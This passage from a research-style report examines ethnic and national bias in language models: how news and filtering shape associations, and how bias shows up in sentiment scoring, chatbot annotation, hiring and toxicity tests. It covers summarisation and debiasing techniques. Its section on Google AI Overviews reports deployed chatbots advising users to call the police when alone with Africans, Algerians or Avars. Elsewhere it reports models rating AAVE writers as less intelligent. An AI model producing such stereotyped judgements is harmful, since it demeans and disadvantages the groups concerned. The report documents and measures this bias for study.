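In the first row, news has a strong skew but makes up so little of the text that removing it barely changes the association. In the second row, removing news nearly halves the association. In the third, removing it strengthens the association because the other text is more skewed.

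The relevant figure is news's share of the text about a group, which can be much larger than its share of the whole corpus. Outlets with a high rating for factual reporting supply well under 1% of FineWeb. But if English-language writers rarely discuss a small people outside reports of war, news could still make up most of the training text about them. In that case, removing news would affect that people's name far more than "French" or "Italian". It might also leave the model with almost no text about them, making their name a rare word whose vector a few documents can shift.

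The evidence on whether *n* is larger than *r* is mixed. In the C4 audit, the gap between "Jewish" and "Arab" was smaller in the *New York Times* than in the whole corpus. The Indonesian news model scored lower than the web model, and GPT-2, trained on web pages, mostly had larger sentiment gaps than Huang and colleagues' news model. However, a study of Dutch news found considerably stronger ethnic bias in the articles than in a general BERT-type model. None of these comparisons measured ethnic stereotypes in models that differed only in how much news they had read.

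These results suggest that well-edited news is probably less biased than the unfiltered web text that would replace it. This is less certain for popular newspapers, given the Dutch findings, and when the replacement is educational pages, given the drop in the CrowS-Pairs score. A developer who wants to reduce ethnic bias has more reason to consider which outlets to include than whether to include news at all.

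That judgement is about average scores and could be wrong for a particular association. Shwartz and colleagues found that models trained on web text that included news linked first names with politicians much more often than a model trained on fiction did. News may also be the main source of links between nationalities and terrorism, even if web forums contribute more insults. Removing news could weaken the links to terrorism but leave the model relatively more exposed to the insults.

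### Filters that remove text about minorities

Most developers filter slurs, pornography and abuse out of their web text before training. These filters can remove a disproportionate amount of text by or about minorities, as C4's word list did.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four such filters on sentences from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl. Two are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms that the developers of C4 also used. The other two are programs that estimate whether a text is toxic or hateful. The researchers identified the sex and birthplace of people named in the sentences and searched for words such as nationalities. They then compared how often each filter flagged sentences about people from different parts of the world.

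The figures are most extreme for Central Americans. The list of sexual terms flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned them, while the two programs flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. Nearly all of these flags must therefore have been triggered by sexual vocabulary, not hostile language.

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the figure of 99.3% does not mean that the list would delete almost everything about Central Americans. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention a group, and the filters flag only ten of them, each for a sexual word on the list. The list's rate would be 100%, although 990 sentences would remain. The comparison shows which filters tend to flag each group's sentences, but not how much of each group's text they would remove.

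Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided which ones they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters' error rate on ordinary text is probably lower. The students' agreement with each other was moderate after correcting for chance.

Their reasons show why a better word list would not solve the problem. In 37 cases they wanted to keep a sentence because it represented a group that might otherwise be missing, and in 32 they wanted to remove one because it sexually objectified people on the basis of race. All four filters had passed one of these objectifying sentences, an advertisement that contained no slur or explicit term. A filter can therefore keep a demeaning sentence like this one while removing a harmless sentence about a Black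 singer's lyrics.

A filter of this kind could strengthen the association between group B and crime in the imaginary archive, where 100 of the 500 articles that mention B are about crime. Suppose the filter deletes 150 of the other 400, perhaps because they quote song lyrics or discuss sexual health, but keeps the crime reports because journalists write them in neutral language. The same 100 crime reports then make up 29% of the remaining 350 articles instead of 20%, and the PMI between B and crime rises from 2 to about 2.5.

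Stranisci and colleagues did not train models on the filtered and unfiltered text, so the size of this effect is unknown. It would depend on whether the filters delete more of a group's ordinary text than of its crime coverage. A developer could check that before training by measuring each group's share of crime articles before and after every filter.

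## From association to harm

A biased association causes harm only when someone uses the model's output, for example to rate a review, delete a comment or answer a question. Most of the evidence about this step comes from laboratory tests of one task at a time, and a smaller part comes from products already in public use.

### Rating the tone of a sentence

In ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a tutorial from July 2017, the programmer Robyn Speer built a sentiment classifier by following common practice. Companies use such classifiers to monitor social media, sort customer feedback and even trade shares. Like Sweeney and Najafian two years later, Speer trained the classifier on a published list of positive and negative words, in this case with GloVe vectors learned from web pages. It got 95% of the words in a separate test set right, and it gives each word *w*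 a score:

*s*(*w*) = ln P(positive | *w*) − ln P(negative | *w*)

The score of a sentence is the average over its words.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

Averaging the scores of the words in a sentence makes the gap between names look smaller than it is. "My name is Emily" has four words, so a difference of 2.7 between the sentences means that "Emily" and "Shaniqua" differ by about 10.8. That is more than half the distance between "low-cost" (9.2) and "fidget" (−9.9), two words from the test set.

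Speer then scored 153 names in four groups (white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim) and calculated an *F*-value, which divides the variation between the groups by the variation within them. It was 13.0 for the GloVe vectors and 15.6 for the Google News vectors, so Speer rated the news-trained vectors as worse. Caliskan and colleagues and Sweeney and Najafian both measured less bias in Google News than in GloVe. These results don't necessarily conflict. *F* rises when names within a group have similar scores, even if the gap between groups stays the same, and does not show which group has the lower scores. "Alya", from the Arab and Muslim list, scored 3.92 on the GloVe vectors, compared with 2.16 for "Megan" and 0.39 for "Hank". The safest conclusion is that a developer could not avoid the problem by choosing vectors trained on news.

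The classifier was a demonstration, but Speer had seen the same effect when analysing restaurant reviews with word vectors, which gave Mexican restaurants lower scores for no good reason. Those restaurants would lose customers if a website ranked them this way, though the tutorial does not mention a website that did.

### Labelling texts with a chatbot

Many researchers and companies now ask a chatbot to label texts, a job they call annotation. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, between January and March 2026. The main experiment was a counterfactual test with names:

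1. Choose 40 first names for each of five groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White.
2. Put a name into one of 211 short introductions that do not mention race.
3. Pair each text with a copy that has a White name of the same gender.
4. Ask the model a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether the person is intelligent. There were 39 of these questions.
5. Subtract the share of "yes" answers for the White names from the share for the other group.

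The models gave 4,009,521 usable answers. A gap of +0.01 means one more "yes" per 100 texts. The 19 models, 39 questions and four comparisons with White names produced 2,964 gaps to test. About 148 would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by chance, so Törnberg used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. After this correction, 116 gaps (3.9%) were significant. The table shows some of the main effects.

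| Names | Judgement, compared with White names | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | less self-disciplined | −0.060 | 18 of 19 | 7 |
| Black | more gossipy | +0.019 | 18 of 19 | 2 |
| Black | more aggressive | +0.012 | 18 of 19 | 1 |
| Arab | less good at communicating | −0.024 | 17 of 19 | 2 |
| Arab | less angry | −0.024 | 18 of 19 | 3 |
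| Asian | more intelligent | +0.043 | 17 of 19 | 4 |
| Asian | less confident | −0.036 | 18 of 19 | 3 |
| Asian | less of a leader | −0.032 | 17 of 19 | 2 |
| Hispanic | more intelligent | +0.036 | 17 of 19 | 1 |
| Hispanic | more likely to be poor | +0.022 | 18 of 19 | 1 |

Most models rated all four groups as less self-disciplined than people with White names. The results for Asian names match a stereotype that researchers call the bamboo ceiling, in which Asian people are seen as clever but unsuited to lead. Nearly all the models rated people with Arab names as less angry, which contradicts a familiar stereotype.

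Most of these gaps are small, and few are significant on their own. The agreement between models is stronger evidence. If each model's gap were equally likely to go either way, at least 18 of the 19 would go the same way only about once in 13,000 tries. But the models are not independent, because they were trained on overlapping text and tested on the same names. An oddity in the list of names would therefore affect all 19.

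The list of names has some oddities. Törnberg chose names whose vectors lay closest to phrases such as "Black American community". The names for Black women include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which were popular generations ago, while those for White women include Madison and Emily. Some of the gap between Black and White names could therefore be due to age. Aretha, Denzel and Luther are each the name of a very famous person, and the names for Arab men include Rajesh and Alain.

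The texts also contained little besides the name for the models to judge, so the name probably mattered more than it would in most real texts. The paper describes the texts as 80 to 200 words long, but its template has only a greeting with the name and two short sentences on topics such as enjoying quiet moments at home.

Even a small gap could mislead a researcher. Suppose a political scientist has a model label 10,000 signed messages from Black authors and 10,000 from White authors, and 10% of each set are in fact aggressive. If the model labels the White authors' messages correctly but overstates the Black authors' rate by 1.2 percentage points, it will mark 1,000 of the White authors' messages and 1,120 of the Black authors' messages as aggressive. That difference is statistically significant (*z* ≈ 2.8), so the political scientist might publish a racial difference that the model created.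 The study's conclusions would then affect people who never used the model.

In a second experiment, Törnberg gave the models pairs of texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The gaps were much larger than those for names.

| Judgement of the AAVE version | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction |
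|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| By an educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| By someone hireable | −0.305 | 19 of 19 |
| By an intelligent person | −0.179 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +0.091 | 18 of 19 |

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had some of the most extreme results. It rated 94% of the standard texts as professional and none of the AAVE texts. It predicted prison for the writers of 22% of the AAVE texts and none of the standard texts.

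The gap in "professional tone" is the hardest to interpret, because the model's ratings might reflect what employers expect, and the study has no human ratings for comparison. Those expectations do not explain the gaps for intelligence or prison. The experiment used only 15 pairs of introductions and 20 pairs of angry or frustrated messages. Törnberg produced the AAVE versions by applying a list of grammatical features to the standard texts, so they may sound less natural than a real speaker's writing.

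### Names and dialect in hiring

One of the 39 questions was whether the person was hireable, so the experiment also works as a hiring audit.

| Names | Hireability gap from White names | Models that favoured the group |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | +0.076 | 19 of 19 |
| Black | +0.031 | 19 of 19 |
| Asian | +0.030 | 17 of 19 |
| Hispanic | −0.001 | 7 of 19 |

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, employers favoured White names. These models favoured minority names over White ones, except for Hispanic names, which showed no clear pattern. The preference for Arab names was significant in 12 models, but the preference for Black names was not significant in any single model. Törnberg suggests that post-training has overcorrected, because auditors and journalists check for hiring bias more than for any other kind. That would explain why the same models still rated people with Black names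 as less self-disciplined. But the study did not test the models as they were before post-training, so this explanation is a conjecture.

A company that tested its hiring software only by changing the names on applications could conclude that the software was fair, or even that it favored minorities. But the same software might still score applicants lower for writing in AAVE. Many applicants probably use standard English in cover letters, so dialect bias could matter more if a program rates transcripts of spoken interviews.

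All of this evidence comes from laboratory tests. The models answered a question about a few sentences, with no job description, work history or competing applicants, and their answers didn't affect anyone's employment. A real screening program might also rank applicants, and then even a small gap in scores could decide who gets an interview.

### Comments wrongly flagged as toxic

Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments, and a wrongly flagged comment may be removed or held for a moderator. Ahn and Oh examined a public set of comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. They trained a BERT classifier on part of the set and used the rest to calculate its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless comments it flagged as toxic.

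| Country named in the comment | False positive rate | Toxic share of the training comments |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 12.90% | 6.49% |
| Iraq | 10.34% | 4.20% |
| Iran | 8.39% | 8.09% |
| France | 2.96% | 2.09% |
| Ireland | 2.10% | 2.75% |
| Italy | 1.72% | 2.03% |

At these rates, the classifier would wrongly flag 129 of every 1,000 harmless comments about Afghanistan and 17 of every 1,000 about Italy. This would most affect people who often write about Afghanistan, including Afghans. The test used stored comments, so it does not show that any website deleted such comments.

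The training comments partly explain the difference. The odds that a comment was toxic were 0.021 if it named Italy and 0.088 (8.09 to 91.91) if it named Iran, about 4.2 times as high. Suppose the classifier gives a comment that names Italy a 20% chance of being toxic. If it treats the country as separate evidence from the rest of the wording, replacing "Italy" with "Iran" multiplies the odds by 4.2 and raises the chance to about 51%. A program that flags everything above 50% would then flag the comment.

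Among the three Middle Eastern and Central Asian countries, Iran has the highest toxic share but the lowest false positive rate, so the fit is not perfect. The rates are also given without the number of comments used to calculate them. Four errors in 31 comments would give 12.90%, and three in 29 would give 10.34%, so the exact order of the countries may mean little. The contrast between these three countries and all three European countries is more convincing.

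After Speer's tutorial, some critics objected that nobody built serious systems that way. ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017) answered by pointing to a released product with a similar problem. Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, gave higher scores to names such as DeShawn. According to ConceptNet, the service's developers denied that it had any inherent bias against non-white names and attributed the higher scores to how it handled words outside its vocabulary, which contained all the typical names of white Americans.

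If that is right, a commenter called DeShawn is no better off, but the likely cause is different. The service could penalise a name without having learned anything hostile about it. The problem would then come from which names were common enough to enter the vocabulary, and removing negative articles about people called DeShawn would not fix it.

### Names that programs fail to recognise

Before a program can index an article by the people in it, it has to find their names. Developers often train programs for this task, called named entity recognition, on newswire articles in which people have marked the names by hand. If a program recognises "Emily Clark" but misses "Nguyen Thi Lan", then Nguyen Thi Lan will be absent from any index or database that depends on the program. A shortage of such names in the training articles can cause this even if the program has learned no hostile association.

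*Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2020) used lists of names typical of particular groups to test programs trained on English text. It suggests that programs trained in other languages might also favour names from the cultures where those languages are spoken. It also notes that full names with demographic information are harder to find than first names, which census portals list, and that it is unclear how to compare a mistake on a first name with a mistake on another part of the name. If a program marks only "Lan" as a person in "Nguyen Thi Lan", an index will contain an entry that nobody can match to her. Like the toxicity figures, the paper's results measure a program's errors in laboratory tests, not the number of people missing from a real database.

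### Summaries of news articles

A summary should contain only what the article contains, which leaves a model less room for its own associations. But models sometimes add information that the article does not support, which researchers call hallucination. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) traced the link between names and nationalities from pre-training to the summaries that models wrote, where the bias appeared as hallucinated facts. For instance, a model might call a swimmer with a Japanese name Japanese even though the article does not say so.

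Such an error misinforms readers and can misrepresent the person, particularly when the summary describes an immigrant's child as a foreigner. *AdvSumm* (2025) reports a similar test for every pairing of original and substituted nationality in its set. BART, an older summarisation model, hallucinated Asian nationalities significantly more often than a version with extra training against this kind of error. In another example from the paper, a summary mentions three wounded people who do not appear in the article.

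Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, looked for a different problem: whether a model is more likely to leave a person out of a summary because of their name. They took newswire articles and replaced the people's first and last names with typically Black or white ones. This produced 12,240 versions, 20 for each original article, with half the people in each version getting Black names and half white ones. If *p* is the probability that the summary mentions a person from one group, and *q* the probability for the other, the bias score is

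[ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] / [ *q* / (1 − *q*) ] − 1

with the favoured group on top. A score of 0 means that the names make no difference.

Six of the seven models, including three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, scored between 0.01 and 0.04, which was consistent with no bias. The seventh, a version of BART trained on BBC articles and their one-sentence summaries, scored 0.17, favouring people with Black names. At this score, if a summary mentioned 40% of the people with white names, it would mention about 44% of those with Black names. The summaries did not differ significantly in quality between the two groups.

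This mostly null result is informative because the method can detect bias. When Steen and Markert told a Llama 2 model to focus on the women in an article, its score for gender rose from 0.04 to 0.71. They caution that news summarisers often rely on the first few sentences, so names may have little chance to affect what they include. Tasks that combine several articles could give a different result.

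The null result is compatible with the findings of Ladhak and colleagues. Steen and Markert did not test for racial bias in hallucinations, because that would have required a program to guess the race of every invented person. They also define an unbiased summary as one faithful to the article. If a newspaper reports an Afghan suspect's nationality and omits a German suspect's, faithful summaries will do the same and still get a perfect score. Someone who reads only summaries would therefore receive the newspaper's selection of stories unchanged, even from a summariser that adds no bias of its own.

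### Warnings about being alone with someone

The clearest recent incidents involve AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google displays above its search results. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 20 August 2026) followed up a Reddit user's discovery. When Tangermann and Christian searched for "I'm alone with an African", the generated answer included advice to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe, along with a statement that being alone with someone was a concern only if they felt threatened. A search about an Indian produced similar advice. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that a search about a Briton produced the suggestion of a cup of tea.

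The French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two such searches on 23 August. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, quotes both answers. The one about an Italian recommended enjoying his Italian charm, but trusting one's intuition if one felt unsafe. The one about an Algerian brought up danger in its second sentence and gave the police's phone number. Both answers mentioned safety, perhaps because the French wording made clear that a woman was alone with a man, but the police came up only when the man was Algerian.

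In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026) reproduced a harmful answer about a Muslim, but not about a Christian or a Hindu. Other users reported harmful answers about other religions and identities. Mitra, who researches information retrieval, thinks the answers almost certainly depended on the user, place and time, and perhaps also varied because the model sampled from several possible answers.

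This variation makes screenshots poor evidence of how common the warnings were. People are more likely to post a shocking answer than a dull one, and some answers did not fit the pattern. A search about a Haitian, for example, returned the answer that nationality made no difference. A fair estimate would require repeating the same query many times for each nationality, from the same place, and reporting how often a warning appeared for each nationality.

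Google replied on X on 20 August that results for this type of search "are not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It also said the responses depended on the exact search and were not specific to any group. By 26 August, Hajdari reports, the same searches produced general answers or requests for more context. On 2 October, however, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported new contrasts in Russian. AI Overviews suggested spending a pleasant time with a Belarusian, but for an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people of the Caucasus, it recommended looking for the police. Life.ru is a tabloid, but if its account is right, Google's changes in August did not solve the problem for every language and group.

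Saliou tested three other chatbots, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, for the French news site Next and found similar biases. To varying degrees, all three favoured the Western nationalities in the test and disfavoured several African ones. They also all represented Roma people as dangerous. Gemini responded to the bare statement, while ChatGPT and Claude gave a comparable answer only after Next rephrased it as a question.

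Released products gave these answers to members of the public. The answers demeaned the groups concerned whether or not anyone followed the advice. It would be a far more serious harm if someone called the police on an innocent person because of an answer, but Hajdari's article mentions no such case.

None of these sources traces the warnings to news text. Hajdari mentions news archives only as one kind of text, along with forums and social media, on which companies train chatbots. The warnings could have at least three causes:

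- The model may have learned in pre-training to associate some nationalities with danger.
- Post-training may have taught it to offer emergency numbers whenever a user might be at risk, and the association then determined when it did so.
- AI Overviews draws on web pages that it finds for each search, so the warning may have come from one of those pages.

Google has pointed to the last of these in another case. In July 2026 users noticed that AI Overviews gave different kinds of answers when asked whether it was acceptable to want only a white doctor or only a Black one. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026), the company blamed the websites that AI Overviews had drawn on. That explanation fits Next's results less well, because three chatbots from different companies had similar biases. But chatbots can also search the web,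 so the comparison would be more useful with search switched off.

### Pre-training or the task's own data

Much of the research concerns fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a pre-trained model on labelled examples of one task. If bias in the task comes from these examples, cleaning them may be enough, but developers have to change the model or its corpus to address bias from pre-training.

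Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes learned in pre-training turn into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. They reduced the bias in pre-trained models and then fine-tuned the models for two classification tasks. The reduction did little to make the finished classifiers fairer. A statistical analysis suggested that bias in the fine-tuning data explained the classifiers' behaviour better. In simplified form, such an analysis fits

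*D* = *a* + *b* · *U* + *c* · *T*

where *D* is the unequal treatment by the finished classifier, *U* the bias measured before fine-tuning and *T* the bias in the task's data. The finding is that *T* accounts for more of *D* than *U* does.

The effect of *U* could also appear weak because *U* was poorly measured. If *U* were the only factor and half the variation in its measured value were noise, the analysis would find only half the true value of *b*. Tests of bias in pre-trained models are often noisy, as the effects of random seeds and rewording show, so pre-training could matter more than the analysis suggests. Steed and colleagues also found that changing how often certain words co-occurred in the fine-tuning data did not work on pre-trained models, which suggests that pre-training does matter.

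Ahn and Oh's toxicity classifier could have learned its bias from its training comments, which were more often toxic when they named Iran or Afghanistan, or from BERT's pre-training, in which the model had already learned to associate some countries with enemies. When Ahn and Oh had the English model fill in the country in "A person from … is an enemy", its top three choices were America, Iraq and Syria. Neither source consisted of newspaper articles, since the classifier was trained on comments and BERT was pre-trained on Wikipedia and books.

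Speer's classifier is a much clearer case of transfer. Its labelled examples were positive and negative words, such as "easygoing" and "unpopular", not personal names, so the difference between "Emily" and "Shaniqua" must have come from the word vectors. The hate speech experiment by Feng and colleagues is also evidence of transfer, since the results varied with the politics of the pre-training text. The study of invented nationalities is further evidence, because Ladhak and colleagues traced the same link between names and nationalities in the models before and after the models learned to summarise.

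Transfer should be strongest when the task's data don't cover a case. A toxicity classifier trained on many labelled comments about Iran has plenty of task data to learn from, good or bad. If a classifier has never been trained on an example with a name in it, it must rely on its vectors when a name appears. When a chatbot annotates texts from instructions alone, as in Törnberg's study, any bias must come from pre-training, post-training or the wording of the instructions. The result of Steed and colleagues is therefore a good reason to check fine-tuning data, but it applies less well to a chatbot that a company uses without fine-tuning.

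Sometimes the training data for the task itself are news. In Steen and Markert's gender experiment, the BART model trained on BBC summaries inserted the name of the columnist Farai Sevenzo 352 times into summaries of articles that did not mention him. Many of its summaries began with a stock phrase about a series of letters from African-American journalists, which the model had evidently learned from the BBC articles and applied to unrelated ones. The error is odd rather than hostile, but it can be traced to news text more directly than any of the Google cases. It also shows that a model can pick up patterns from news during fine-tuning even when a developer has excluded news from pre-training.

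### Harm through repeated portrayal

A single demeaning answer may do little damage, but millions of people may read similar answers and come to think worse of a group. For Roma people, this would add to an existing problem. Hajdari notes that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has repeatedly found that they face some of the highest rates of discrimination in Europe, along with frequent negative stereotypes in the media and everyday speech. If a chatbot describes them as dangerous, a landlord or an employer could take that as confirmation from a neutral source.

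That chain of events is plausible, but the studies of labels, comments and summaries measure only what the models produce, not whether readers changed their opinions or treated anyone differently. The reports about AI Overviews document real offence and public criticism, but not how the answers affected people who believed them. The evidence for this kind of harm is therefore much weaker than the evidence that models produce stereotypes.

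To begin to fill the gap, researchers could randomly assign people to read either the warnings about Algerians or neutral answers to the same question, then ask both groups some weeks later whether they would rent a room to an Algerian. The delay matters because a change of opinion that disappears within an hour would do less harm. A second version could show some people one biased answer and others twenty, to find out whether repetition strengthens the effect.

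The harm outside the laboratory would still be hard to estimate. Researchers who study newspapers can use an archive to count how often articles about Moroccans mention crime. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and outsiders usually have no archive of them. Google can change an answer within days, as it did in August, and leave only screenshots. Researchers would need the company's logs to find out how many people saw a warning about Algerians and how many got a neutral answer to the same search.

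## Reducing the bias

To reduce bias, developers can change the training text, the training process, the finished model or the instructions they give it. Nearly all of these techniques lower the bias score on the test their inventors chose, but fewer have lowered it on a different test. Researchers have tried many of them only on gender bias or on text other than news.

### Swapping names in the training text

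If a corpus links one group with crime more than it does another, a developer can swap the words for the two groups. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) describes the usual procedure, called counterfactual data augmentation. A program copies every sentence that contains a word for one of the groups, replaces that word with its counterpart for the other group, and adds the copy to the training text. The table applies this to the imaginary archive, assuming that no article names both groups.

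| | Articles naming the group | Of these, about crime | Crime share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Group B, before | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Either group, after | 10,500 | 600 | 5.7% |

After the swap, the corpus gives a model no basis for connecting B with crime more than A. The original articles have to stay in the corpus, because exchanging the names everywhere would only transfer B's 20% to A. A developer who doesn't want a larger corpus can instead exchange the names in a random half of the articles, which gives about the same shares.

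Personal names are harder to swap than group terms because a name has no obvious counterpart. *It's All in the Name* (2019), a study of gender, paired the 2,500 most frequent names of each sex in US records, matching them on frequency and on how strongly each name belonged to one sex. If a program replaced a very common male name with a rare female one, the rare name would then appear mostly in male contexts and take on the male name's associations. Matching names across ethnic groups is difficult. In C4, the median white man's name occurs about five times as often as the median Hispanic man's, so many common names would have no partner of similar frequency.

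Replacements also have to fit the sentence. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses a language model to choose among candidates, so that "young researcher" becomes "senior researcher" rather than "oldmen researcher". *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) uses a program that rewrites a sentence to refer to a different gender, a different age group or one of six US racial and ethnic groups. The paper states that it does not recommend the method for every task.

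Trhlik and colleagues applied this rewriting to race and gender in their small corpus and then trained a model from scratch. Bias fell more than when they only added gender-swapped copies, and the model's language ability improved slightly. Their combined bias score does not show how much of the reduction concerned ethnicity. In a separate test, they continued training existing BERT-type models on Wikipedia text with racial terms swapped. This also reduced bias, though less than swapping gender terms did, and the models' language scores dropped.

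The same researchers tested the effect of deleting offensive text. Classifiers had marked about 3.4% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful. Deleting them all clearly reduced bias, and did so more than deleting the same number of harmless sentences. Having a Llama model rewrite the toxic sentences helped surprisingly little, perhaps because it introduced that model's own biases. A known risk of deletion is that toxicity filters can also discard ordinary text about minorities.

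Training a model on swapped text in one language may not reduce its bias in another. *Bias Beyond English* cites an experiment in which further training on swapped English text made a multilingual version of BERT more biased in French and German.

Swapping racial groups in training text to reduce bias is a problem for news, because news describes real events. In the Charleston church shooting, a white man killed Black worshippers. An article with the races swapped would be false, and a model trained on both versions would get conflicting accounts of the shooting. Swapping is safer in fiction or invented examples. In news, a developer could swap only the first names of private individuals, but a program would first have to recognise who is a public figure.

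### Lowering the weight of biased articles

Instead of rewriting an article, a developer can make it count for less. McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, built on the method by which Brunet and colleagues estimate how much each article adds to a WEAT effect size. McGovern used that contribution, written β, to adjust the table of co-occurrences from which GloVe learns:

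new count = old count − β · (the article's own count)

Suppose two words co-occur 40 times in the corpus, five of them in one article. If β is 0.2, the count falls to 39. If the article reduces the bias and β is −0.2, the count rises to 41. The program then estimates new vectors for the words in the test without retraining from scratch. McGovern compares this to source criticism, the humanities practice of judging a document's reliability before using it.

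In vectors trained on Simple English Wikipedia, the association of men with science and women with the arts fell from 0.577 to 0.461, and the association of weapons with unpleasant words fell from 1.04 to 0.964. The vectors did about as well as before on an analogy test, and the corpus lost no text. Keeping all the text matters most for small ethnic groups, because a corpus may contain little about them.

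The improvement is modest, and McGovern measured it with the same word lists that determined the weights, so a lower score does not show that related words also changed. Each additional bias needs its own set of weights. The experiment did not involve ethnic names or newspaper articles.

### An extra penalty during training

Huang and colleagues, who measured how differently a news-trained model wrote about ten countries, also tried to train the difference away. They first trained the model in the normal way. They then continued with the passages that contained one of the words under test, such as a country name. Whenever the model reached such a word, say "Libya", a program made a second version of the passage so far with another country, say "Iceland". Training then minimised

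loss = *L*(*x*) + *λ* · *d*( *h*(*x*), *h*(*x*′) )

Here *L*(*x*) is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. The vectors *h*(*x*) and *h*(*x*′) are the model's internal representations of the two versions, and *d* is 1 minus their cosine similarity. If the cosine similarity is 0.9 and *λ* is 10, then *d* is 0.1 and the second term adds 1 to the loss. A larger *λ* puts more pressure on the model to treat the two countries alike.

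This form of the penalty also applies to harmless differences, such as which language people speak in each country. Huang and colleagues therefore tried a second form, which passes both vectors through a sentiment classifier and compares only the results. In principle, the model can then still represent facts about Libya, as long as it does not predict bad news there more than in Iceland.

With this second form, the distance between people's ratings of texts beginning "Libya is" and "Iceland is" fell from 0.291 to 0.155. Some bias probably remained, since chance alone would usually produce a distance below 0.1. Automatic scores also improved for all ten countries, generally more with a larger *λ*, but the texts then had less to do with the country in the prompt.

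| *λ* | News model: texts that name the country | News model: perplexity | Wikipedia model: texts that name the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra penalty | 23.0% | 17.9 | 31.1% |
| 10 | 21.7% | 17.9 | 10.9% |
| 100 | 19.6% | 18.0 | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 12.8% | 18.1 | 2.1% |

Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, hardly changed. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A developer who checked only perplexity would not have noticed that the Wikipedia model had almost stopped naming the country it was writing about. A model that ignores the country would get a perfect fairness score but be useless to someone who wanted to read about a particular country, such as Libya.

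### Removing a direction from finished vectors

A developer who downloads finished vectors can still edit them. In their 2016 paper on gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the part of each neutral word's vector that pointed along the difference between "he" and "she". Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended the method to several groups at once:

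1. Choose sets of parallel words with one word for each group. For religion, "church", "synagogue" and "mosque" could form such a set.
2. Subtract the set's average vector from each word in it, which leaves only the differences between the groups.
3. Find the few directions along which these differences vary most.
4. Remove the part of each neutral word's vector that lies in those directions, and rescale what remains to a length of 1.

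With a single direction **b** of length 1, the last step is

**w**′ = ( **w** − (**w**·**b**)**b** ) / | **w** − (**w**·**b**)**b** |

If the bias direction **b** is (1, 0) and a word's vector is (0.6, 0.8), subtracting the vector's component along **b** leaves (0, 0.8). Rescaling gives (0, 1), which has no component in the bias direction. In full removal, the program also adjusts the group words so that every neutral word is equally far from each of them. A gentler version removes part of the bias and is designed to preserve the similarities between words.

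Manzini and colleagues tried both on word2vec vectors trained on about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users. They measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between group words and stereotype words. A distance of 1 means no association.

| | Before | Full removal | Partial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All four changes were statistically significant, and performance on other tasks suffered little. With full removal, a program that labels parts of speech lost 1.2 points of accuracy for race and 3.5 for religion, while programs for two other tasks improved slightly. However, the measure is an average over the groups, so differences between them can cancel out. If one group's distance from the stereotypes were 0.8 and another's 1.2, the average would be a perfect 1.

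In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued that removing a gender direction from word vectors leaves much of the bias in place. The removal changes how close "nurse" is to "she", but "nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which have the same stereotype. They took the Google News vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had treated this way and selected the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards men and the 500 that had leaned most towards women. A program that sorted these words into two clusters, without being told about gender, matched the original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before treatment. A classifier trained on 1,000 words correctly predicted the original lean of 4,000 others 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before treatment.

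The debiasing treatment left most of the bias in place but kept the test from detecting it. A program that compares résumés with job descriptions could still learn to favor men from the words that cluster together, even if its input contained no gendered words.

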